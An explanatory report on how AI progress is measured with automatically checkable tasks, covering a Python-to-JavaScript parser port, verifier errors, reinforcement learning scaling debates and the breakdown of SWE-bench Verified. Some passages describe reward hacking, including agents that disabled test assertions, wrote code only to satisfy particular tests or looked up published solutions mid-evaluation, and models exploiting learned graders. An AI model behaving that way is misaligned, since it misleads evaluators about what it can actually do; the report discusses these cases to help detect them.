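# Measuring sustained AI progress with long tasks that can be checked automatically

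## Checkable tasks and what counts as sustained progress

Much of the evidence on whether artificial intelligence (AI) keeps improving comes from tasks that a computer can mark. An AI model (here nearly always a large language model, which reads and writes text and code) produces a program, and a computer runs a fixed set of tests on it and counts the failures. This costs little and needs no human judge, so developers can train models on these tasks and evaluators can repeat them thousands of times to compare models. A model can also run the tests while it works to find its own mistakes. The scores are harder to interpret than to collect, because they can rise without any gain in ability and can stop rising while ability still grows.

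Moving a program from one programming language to another is a typical task of this kind. In *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes doing this with JustHTML, a parser that reads the source text of a web page and works out the page's structure. Real web pages are full of errors, and the HTML5 standard specifies how a parser must handle them, so even a broken page has one correct reading. A public test suite, html5lib-tests, contains thousands of HTML samples, each with the correct parser output. The tests don't depend on the parser's programming language, so the suite that had checked the Python version could also check a JavaScript version.

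The suite is the automated check, a program that decides or scores success without human judgement (researchers also call it a verifier). The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A model by itself produces only text. To open files or run tests, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Willison used OpenAI's Codex CLI. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which can write code, run the tests, read the failures and try again. An agent's budget is the amount of money, time or tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) it may use on one attempt. Willison's budget came from a monthly subscription with an allowance for every five hours. The agent used up the allowance partway through and waited 39 minutes for it to renew.

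Willison's agent wrote 9,000 lines of JavaScript in roughly four hours from eight short prompts. By his count, the code passed about 9,200 tests. The agent's closing summary listed no failures and 13 skipped tests, all involving scripts. At list prices, the tokens would have cost about $29. Willison concluded that anyone who can reduce a problem to a robust test suite can leave an agent looping on it and be fairly confident that it will eventually succeed.

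### What makes a task checkable

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, take far less effort to check than to do, while others take more. Fact-checking every claim in an essay, for example, can take longer than writing it. Preparing a test suite in advance can make a task easier to check. Reading a stranger's parser line by line to see whether it is correct is slow, but once somebody has written good tests, a computer can check it quickly.

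Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training a model:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking one solution takes seconds
- many checks can run at the same time
- the verdict follows the quality of the solution closely
- the score ranks good solutions, where a bare pass or fail would not

Most benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) lack the last property, but averaging passes and failures over many tasks still gives a graded score. Wei derives a "verifier's law" from the list, under which the ease of training a model to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. The training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it toward the attempts that pass.

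METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, points out that any task a computer can grade can also serve as a training environment. To keep gradable tasks from overstating real-world performance, evaluators therefore have to make them more realistic than the ones laboratories already train on, which is hard. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be optimised for. Checkable tasks therefore probably test models on the kind of work they have been trained on most.

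### Passing bad work and failing good work

An automated check can pass bad work or fail good work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the checks that developers use in training, calls the first error a false positive and the second a false negative.

Tests of programs tend towards false positives, because a suite tries a limited number of inputs and a program that goes wrong on some other input can still pass. Checks that compare a final answer with an answer key tend towards false negatives, since a program that matches text may treat "0.5" as wrong when the key has "1/2". But according to Gupta and Joshi, the direction of the error depends on what a check examines and who built it, and a badly written test can reject a sound program. Both errors occurred in a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, as its creator Jarred Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun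 in Rust* (2026). The new version failed a test because it coped with an input that the test expected it to refuse, and it later passed the full suite despite 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did).

The effect on a score is simple to work out. Let *p* be the share of attempts that truly succeed, *a* the share of bad attempts that the check passes, and *b* the share of good attempts that it fails. Averaging Gupta and Joshi's model of checking errors over all attempts gives

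score = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p*

If a check passes 10% of bad work and fails 5% of good work, a model that truly succeeds on 20% of tasks scores 27%, and one that succeeds on 90% scores 86.5%. A real gain of 70 points therefore appears as 59.5. A flawless model scores 95%. Errors at steady rates like these shrink the differences between models and lower the highest expected score, but they keep the models in the right order.

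The rates can change. If a model learns which bad programs pass the check, *a* goes up, and the score rises with no change in *p*. This is reward hacking, which means passing an automated check, or trying to, without doing the task it was meant to test.

### Three things that can improve

"AI keeps improving" may mean that successive models get better. To measure this, evaluators give each new model the same tasks and plot the scores against release dates. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, produces such a curve. So does METR's time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Most statistical arguments about the pace of progress are about the time-horizon curve. Laboratories' records of their own work provide the same type of evidence when they cover several models.

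Sustained progress may also mean that one model gets better as its training continues. The horizontal axis is then the amount of training, and the question is whether more training on checkable rewards keeps improving the model or its performance levels off. Only training experiments test this directly. A curve over release dates cannot settle the question, because a new model may differ from the last one in size, data and method all at once. A company could release a better model every few months even if performance leveled off before the end of each training run.

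Progress can also mean that a single attempt gets better as it runs longer. In the four-hour parser port, the parser improved while GPT-5.2 itself stayed the same. Other examples are large software migrations and optimisation tasks with no top score, such as making a program run faster. Some benchmarks are relevant both to this kind of progress and to comparing models: MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild whole programs, and two collections of long tasks, SWE-Marathon and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.

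These meanings are easily confused in practice because every comparison of models assumes some computing budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends treating capability as a curve over the computing power an agent may use, so a score at one budget is a single point on the curve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* also distinguishes two ways to use a budget. An agent can make one long attempt, with room to explore and repair mistakes, or many short independent attempts in the hope that one succeeds. Both can raise a score, but only the long attempt is evidence that an agent can sustain work on a task.

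### Why length means human time

The parser port ran for about four hours, but run time is a poor measure of the task's length because faster hardware or a larger allowance would have shortened the run without making the port any easier. Evaluators therefore usually state a task's length in human time, which is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to do it. Willison did not time a programmer on the same port, so its length in human time is unknown.

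For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and averages the times of those who succeed. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR presents this average as a measure of difficulty. A two-hour time horizon means that METR expects the model to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, since agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

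The time a task takes a human depends on the human. METR's professionals start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who maintains the same program every day would probably be quicker. Human time still varies much less than an AI's running time, which depends on the model, the scaffold and the company that hosts the model.

METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split into independent parts, so the human times for separate problems can't simply be added together to make a longer task. METR describes a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as "a 1-hour task done 1000 times". A thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could finish them within an hour by taking one each, without knowing what the others had done. In METR's contrasting example, debugging a complex system, length matters because each repair exposes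 a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

The parser port falls somewhere in between. Its 9,200 tests all exercise one program, and a change that fixes one page can break another, so they are not separate tasks. But several workers could do some of the translation at the same time. The time a human would need for a job like this therefore overstates how many dependent steps the agent had to carry out coherently. For any very long task, it helps to know how much of the work could be done in parallel.

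### Four explanations of a score curve

Suppose five successive models score 20%, 45%, 70%, 88% and 89% on a benchmark. The rise could reflect real gains or inflated scores. The flat end could be a plateau, where models have stopped improving or slowed markedly, or saturation, where scores are so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates better models from worse ones. Different explanations can apply to different parts of the curve, and some can be true at the same time.

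A real gain should carry over to new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, written after the models' training data was complete. The later models should beat the earlier ones on these tasks by about the same margin as on the original tasks, and the records of their runs should show them actually doing the work. Such a gain can still be narrow. A model may have become much better at writing programs that have good test suites and hardly better at anything else, and new tasks of the same kind would not reveal that limit.

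Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model's score drops on new tasks because it has no stored answers for them. The new tasks must be as difficult as the original ones, since harder tasks would lower the score even without contamination.

Fresh tasks help much less against reward hacking, because a trick that works on one set of tests may work on the next. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman describe agents that switched off the assertions in a test or added code only to satisfy particular tests, which they call "grader gaming". They also describe agents that searched the internet for a published solution during the attempt. Both behaviors leave traces in the transcripts, which they advise evaluators to review, using AI tools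 to help with the volume.

Held-out tests, which the model never sees while it works, catch some of the same cheating. Willison's agent had the whole html5lib suite on disk, so it could have passed every test by writing a program that stored the expected outputs. That program would have failed on a page from outside the suite.

When scores on a benchmark level off, testing the models on harder tasks of the same kind can show whether the benchmark is saturated. If a model that scored 89% clearly beats one that scored 88% on these harder tasks, the old benchmark was saturated. A benchmark can saturate well below 100% if its check fails good work, and examining the last failures will show whether the work or the check is at fault. At least one model must be able to do some of the harder tasks, because a set on which every model scores zero cannot distinguish between them. Kapoor and colleagues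 warn that repeatedly replacing benchmarks can leave researchers chasing new targets without knowing whether ability has kept pace. The risk is greatest when the new tasks differ in kind from the old ones, because the two sets of scores then cannot be combined into one curve.

Establishing a plateau takes more evidence than any of these. Newer models would have to do no better than older ones on harder tasks where scores were still well below the maximum, and larger budgets would have to make no difference. AISI's point about budgets matters most here, because a score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound, and a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The runs also need to be inspected, since Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent able to do a task may still fail it because of a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it can call a service. The step from 88%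 to 89% is only one release. A plateau would become the most likely explanation only if several more releases scored about the same on tasks that still had room to separate them.

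## Training on checkable rewards: does more of it keep working?

If a model's scores level off while its training on checkable tasks continues, further progress has to come from a stronger starting model, better tasks or a better training method. Since 2024, developers have increased the computing power they use for this training much faster than their total computing power. Some researchers expect progress to slow once the training can no longer outgrow the total.

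### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), a report on models that reason through a problem before answering. DeepSeek started from a base model, which had been trained only to predict text. In each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, with some randomness so that the attempts differed. A program graded all 512 attempts. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and for programming it ran test cases.

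The training procedure then compares each attempt with its group's average. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts at a question pass. The procedure subtracts the average, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (a measure of spread), here 0.43. This gives each pass about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes, to make the passing attempts slightly more likely and the failing ones slightly less likely. A lone pass among 16 would get +3.9, so each success affects the update more when successes are rare. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too much at once.

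DeepSeek trained its model for 10,400 steps, which involved grading about 5.3 million attempts. A person working full time would need about 44 years to grade them at one minute each. The person would also have to grade them quickly, because the model keeps changing and an older version's attempts soon become less representative of what the current version does.

A developer can instead train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use it as the grader. DeepSeek trained such a grader for general helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used only automated checks, because it had seen models exploit learned graders in large-scale training. Even for general requests, it used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in a later training stage.

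Over the 10,400 steps, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, although nobody had told it to reason at length. The score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps. Part of the gain therefore came from learning to use more tokens, which cost money every time someone runs the model.

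### When almost every attempt fails

If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing to the update. With a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one pass in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%, so only about five questions in a step of 32 would contribute. At a success rate of 0.1%, most steps would contain no useful questions. Questions that the model always gets right also contribute nothing, so the most informative ones are those it passes about half the time.

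Long tasks make this worse. If a job has 20 stages, and a model gets through each stage 80% of the time and can't go back to repair a mistake, it would finish the job in about 1.2% of attempts. Each attempt also takes more work. The search agents in *REDSearcher* (2026) started out making about 100 tool calls per attempt, so 16 attempts at one question would take about 1,600 calls and yield 16 grades. A single grade at the end also doesn't show which calls helped.

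Developers can make each attempt more useful for training in several ways, such as starting with tasks the model sometimes passes and moving to harder ones as it improves. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) applies the same idea to the length of an attempt, so that the number of turns an agent may take depends on its competence. It also cites an older result by Hilton and colleagues, from reinforcement learning outside language models, in which longer tasks changed the coefficient of the scaling law but not its exponent. If that carried over to language models, long tasks would multiply the compute needed for training by some factor, but performance would still improve at the same rate as compute grew.

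Another remedy is partial credit. A program that passes 60 of 100 tests gets a higher reward than one that passes 10, so the model can still learn from a group of attempts that all fail. But it may learn to collect the easy points and never finish the task. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared several reward designs on a travel-planning benchmark, using models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models did better under every design, by varying amounts, and the paper concludes that the base model's capacity remained a primary bottleneck.

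Developers can also generate new tasks of whatever length and difficulty they need. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) builds long training examples by chaining pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, so that later work depends on earlier work. Lengthening the examples from about 59,000 to 85,000 tokens raised scores on several benchmarks of long tasks. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, generated more complex environments to train its Composer 2.5 model and gave the model harder tasks.

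### New abilities or better odds

DeepSeek's base model already scored 15.6% on the AIME. The training may have taught it to solve new problems, or it may only have made it more consistent on problems it could sometimes solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

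1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time looks unable to solve it when given one attempt (*k* = 1), but it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at *k* = 128. Further training kept raising pass@1 but lowered pass@256, so the trained models fell further behind at large *k*.

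Lucky guesses could have produced this result, since a model given enough attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

Training can raise a model's average score and still reduce the number of problems it can solve. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. The average rises from 11% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both and the trained model only one. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had concentrated the models' output on solutions they could already produce. They restricted this conclusion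 to the methods of the time and suggested that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit.

Other researchers have since tried both longer training and graded difficulty. In ProRL, a 2025 experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer and reported that it could solve a wider range of problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for graded difficulty. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction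 of Qwen's change on one coding benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues also sorted 16 solutions per question from each model by basic strategy. On average, the base model used 3.24 strategies per question and the trained model used 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used a much faster binary search. The base model might have found the binary search with a few hundred more attempts, so this doesn't prove that the strategy was new. A higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that either, because Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of training, that changing how often a model picks its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves in a fixed number of attempts.

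The distinction is hard to make even in principle, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text and would eventually produce almost any solution if given unlimited attempts. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. For long tasks, the realistic number is small. At the $29 list price of Willison's parser port, 1,024 attempts would cost nearly $30,000, and without a reliable test suite nobody could pick out the successful one. Training that raises the success rate from one in a thousand to one in two is a large practical gain on such tasks, even if Yue and colleagues are right about where the solution came from.

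There is less evidence on agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) varied the number of attempts and the number of rounds of searching within each attempt. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality, and more attempts with one search each can't replace the second search. On 100 questions of this type, with 64 attempts and up to five rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 77 before reinforcement learning and 81 after, gaining five and losing one.

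Zhai and colleagues interpret this as a genuine expansion of ability, but only six questions changed. If each were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Their comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. A copy of the model trained on worked examples of the same 200 training problems solved only 73 questions. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine questions that the copy missed and missed only one that the copy solved. Chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 2% of the time.

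A task that takes two searches is still much shorter than a software project. On the longer searches in *REDSearcher*, reinforcement learning raised the average score over four benchmarks from 47.4 to 51.3, while the number of tool calls fell from about 101 to 90. The model, which had already learned from examples, became more efficient, but its score rose only modestly. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the limits of the base model remain "largely unbreached" and lists sparse rewards among the causes.

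### Where the training curve bends

If the base model sets a limit, the scores should level off as training continues. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured this in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the chips that train AI models). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 others from the same collection. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well:

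*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the pass rate after an amount of compute *C*, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *B* = 1, the model has made half the gain at *M*, two-thirds at twice *M*, 80% at four times and 89% at eight times, so successive doublings beyond *M* add less and less.

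Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000, and the later scores followed it closely. This run had 3.5 times as many training steps as ProRL. More training kept improving the scores, but the gains shrank at a predictable rate as the scores approached a ceiling.

That ceiling is specific to one combination of model, problems and method. Using higher-precision arithmetic in the model's last layer by itself raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, the figure for the best method, so a curve can flatten because of a numerical flaw unrelated to the model's abilities. Other changes, including ordering the problems by difficulty, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones. Using a larger model helped most. According to *Reinforcement Learning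 for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since expanded to cover this experiment, the larger model matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Results from 2026 support the S-shape in some runs and not in others. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that both pass@1 and pass@16 rose on the training tasks in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Plotted against that logarithm, the scores would form a straight line with no visible ceiling, but this does not rule one out, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. Accuracy also rose on tasks outside the training set. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the dispute with Yue and colleagues, whose base models often needed many more to catch up.

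Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of their own runs, and the fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming bent toward a ceiling. Predictions were accurate on mathematics benchmarks but less so on coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had tested their curve mainly on problems like those in training, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

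The choice of score can also affect the shape of the curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games, without a language model. Average reward was hard to predict from compute because the size of a game's rewards does not change smoothly as agents learn. The researchers then compared agents in pairs on the same game levels and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, and the trend gave useful predictions at up to 100 times the compute. But in one of the games the best model size did not grow steadily, and the researchers argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

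Developers can therefore either put more compute into the same run and accept shrinking returns, or raise the performance ceiling with a better base model, new tasks and better methods. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes Cursor taking the second approach. The company first trained an existing model further on text rich in code, and found that better text prediction led to better results from later reinforcement learning.

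### The share of compute

The best-known argument for a slowdown is that compute for reinforcement learning cannot keep growing faster than total training compute. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the cost of a model, so developers could multiply it without spending much more in total. OpenAI said that its o3 model used ten times the training compute of o1, released four months earlier. In May 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, judged that the figure almost certainly referred to reinforcement learning compute alone. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, while the compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning compute to catch up with the total, perhaps within a year, and to grow no faster than the total after that.

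In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated how this affects costs. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining (the initial training to predict text), making it ten times larger raises the total cost by about 9%. Another tenfold increase makes the two costs equal and not quite doubles the total. The next multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. At the launch of its Grok 4 model in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which the two costs were about equal.

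Ord also argued that each increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance only a little. He used a chart that OpenAI had published for o1. Giving the model 100 times more compute to answer each question raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more compute. Ord thought one more tenfold increase might still bring another jump in reasoning ability, but that further gains would then take much more compute.

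Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this rests on very few data points, taken from a chart without numbers on its compute axis. Better methods can also make the curve steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method's curve was more than twice as steep as that of the method DeepSeek used. The cost of answering also falls. An OpenAI model from April 2025 used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, while one from December used 5 million, at roughly a third of the price.

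Fairly good evidence supports the premise that reinforcement learning drove the fast gains. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that all the improvement over 18 months came from later training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently starting with the first reasoning models. All three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. But longer answers and heavier reinforcement learning arrived at about the same time, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

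It is much harder to say how close the share was to its limit. Even for DeepSeek, which published far more than its rivals, estimates of the share differ about fivefold. Khatri and colleagues estimated that reinforcement learning for an early version of R1 used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, while Epoch AI estimated about 20% for R1 itself.

### What has happened since early 2026

Progress on checkable tasks did not slow during 2026, as it should have if the share had reached its limit by early that year and nothing else had made up for it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at AI research and development work, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October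 2025* (2026) covers a separate METR estimate that Anthropic's scores had been rising almost twice as fast since October 2025, the month of Ord's essay. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained much of this, but had no decisive evidence.

The argument is right that reinforcement learning compute can't grow faster than total training compute forever, but progress doesn't have to slow as soon as reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a model that used more compute after pretraining than during it. Cursor applied 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for the previous version, starting from the same pretrained model. Scores on a coding benchmark kept rising, most of all on hard tasks. However, the benchmark is Cursor's own, and the base model may have taken little compute to pretrain. A laboratory with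 a much larger base model would need far more compute to reach the same ratio.

The leading laboratories' total compute has also had room to grow. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading laboratories together probably used less than half. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to keep growing faster than the world total in 2026. A laboratory can also move compute into training from other research. At the three companies Epoch AI examined, final training runs used a minority of research and development compute. Both sources of growth are limited, but they can postpone a slowdown.

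Meanwhile, developers have kept changing the other factors that limit performance. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta's August announcement that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and widened the range of training environments. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. Changes like these can bring progress without reinforcement learning taking a larger share of compute, though much of that progress depends on the total compute budget continuing to grow.

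The 2026 results are therefore evidence against an early slowdown, and against the view that only reinforcement learning's share of compute matters. They are weaker evidence against a later slowdown. The leading laboratories rarely publish how much of their compute goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether the predicted slowdown should have happened by now.

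## SWE-bench Verified: how a coding benchmark lost its ability to measure

In early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely quoted coding benchmarks, seemed to show that AI training was running into a limit. They had risen from 33.2% to 74.9% in about a year, but by only six points in the next six months. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting it. Two months later a model from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, scored 13 points above February's best.

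### From a bug report to a task

Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects, and 850 of them come from the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The projects keep their code on GitHub, where users file bug reports, called issues, and developers submit pull requests to fix the bugs. A project's maintainers decide which pull requests to merge into the program. The researchers looked for merged pull requests that had resolved an issue and changed the project's tests.

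Each task starts with the code as it was before the human fix. The agent gets this code and the text of the issue, and must write a patch, meaning a set of edits, without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the patch must then pass every test in two groups. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the bug is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they show whether the patch has broken anything else.

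This works well when the tests match the issue. In one task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, a user reports that a function crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test runs the function on that expression and checks the result, so any correct fix passes. But in a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user complains that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose. The issue doesn't include that wording, and an agent that made the setting work would fail. Developers write such tests to confirm their own fix, not to grade other people's.

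OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove the unfair tasks. They had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers for each, and excluded a task if even one reviewer raised a serious objection. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks and to vague descriptions in 38.3%. In all, 68.3% of the tasks were excluded. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of those longer than an hour as it could and choosing the others at random. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this Verified set, up from 16% on the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

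Most of the surviving tasks are short. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that 196 of them would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that fixes in the under-15-minute group changed five lines on average. Django supplied nearly half of the tasks, and half of the issues dated from 2020 or earlier. The benchmark therefore measures how well models make small repairs to well-known programs. Any AI developer could have used those programs' code and later fixes for training.

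### The arithmetic of a ceiling

The best score was 80.9% in February 2026. Anthropic reports 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June. The scaffold can account for part of any such rise. Brand and Denain cite a custom scaffold that raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. They also cite a DeepSeek model that scored 33% with their tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own report.

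Chance also affects the score, because another 500 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. If a model truly succeeds on a share *p* of such tasks, the standard error of its score on *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 500, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the 95% margin is about ±2.6 points. Anthropic averages five attempts at each task, which reduces the error from chance variation between attempts but not the error from the choice of tasks.

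Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, since a hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Suppose one model scores 90% and another 92%, a difference of ten tasks. If the higher-scoring model solved 11 tasks that the other failed, and failed one that the other solved, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it solved 20 that the other failed, and failed 10 that the other solved, the chance would be about 10%. Both cases produce the same total scores, so a reader who sees only those can't tell which one occurred.

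Now suppose that 5% of the tasks, or 25, have tests that reject every sound solution. The highest score a model can earn with sound solutions is then 95%. A rise from 90% to 94% may be a large improvement, since it cuts failures on the other tasks from 25 to five. But later models can then gain only one more point with sound solutions, which is well inside the margin of error, and another fivefold reduction in failures would add less than that.

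### How many tasks were broken

Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best entries on the public leaderboard in mid-2025 had solved, examined 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 invalid.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit with a worse result. OpenAI selected 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch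 that uses another name crashes the test. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't requested in the issue. One such task was based on a SymPy pull request that fixed three bugs, and the task described only one of them while the tests covered all three.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4%. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only a little above the 80.9% that models had reached when OpenAI published the audit, which would explain the slowdown.

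Mythos Preview then solved 93.9% of the tasks, or about 470. Even if it solved all 418 tasks outside the faulty group, it must also have passed more than 50 of the 82 that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. Some of those tasks may have been fairer than the auditors thought. The model might also have inferred the names that developers gave new functions from each project's habits, or memorized them.

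The jump from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% to 93.9% is hard to interpret because the benchmark's ceiling is uncertain. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Claude Mythos system card preview* converted the two scores into 50% time horizons and got a rise from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. But the commenter had never published the conversion method, because the benchmark seemed certain to saturate well below 100%, and without knowing where, "the derived time horizons could really be anything".

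### Answers from memory

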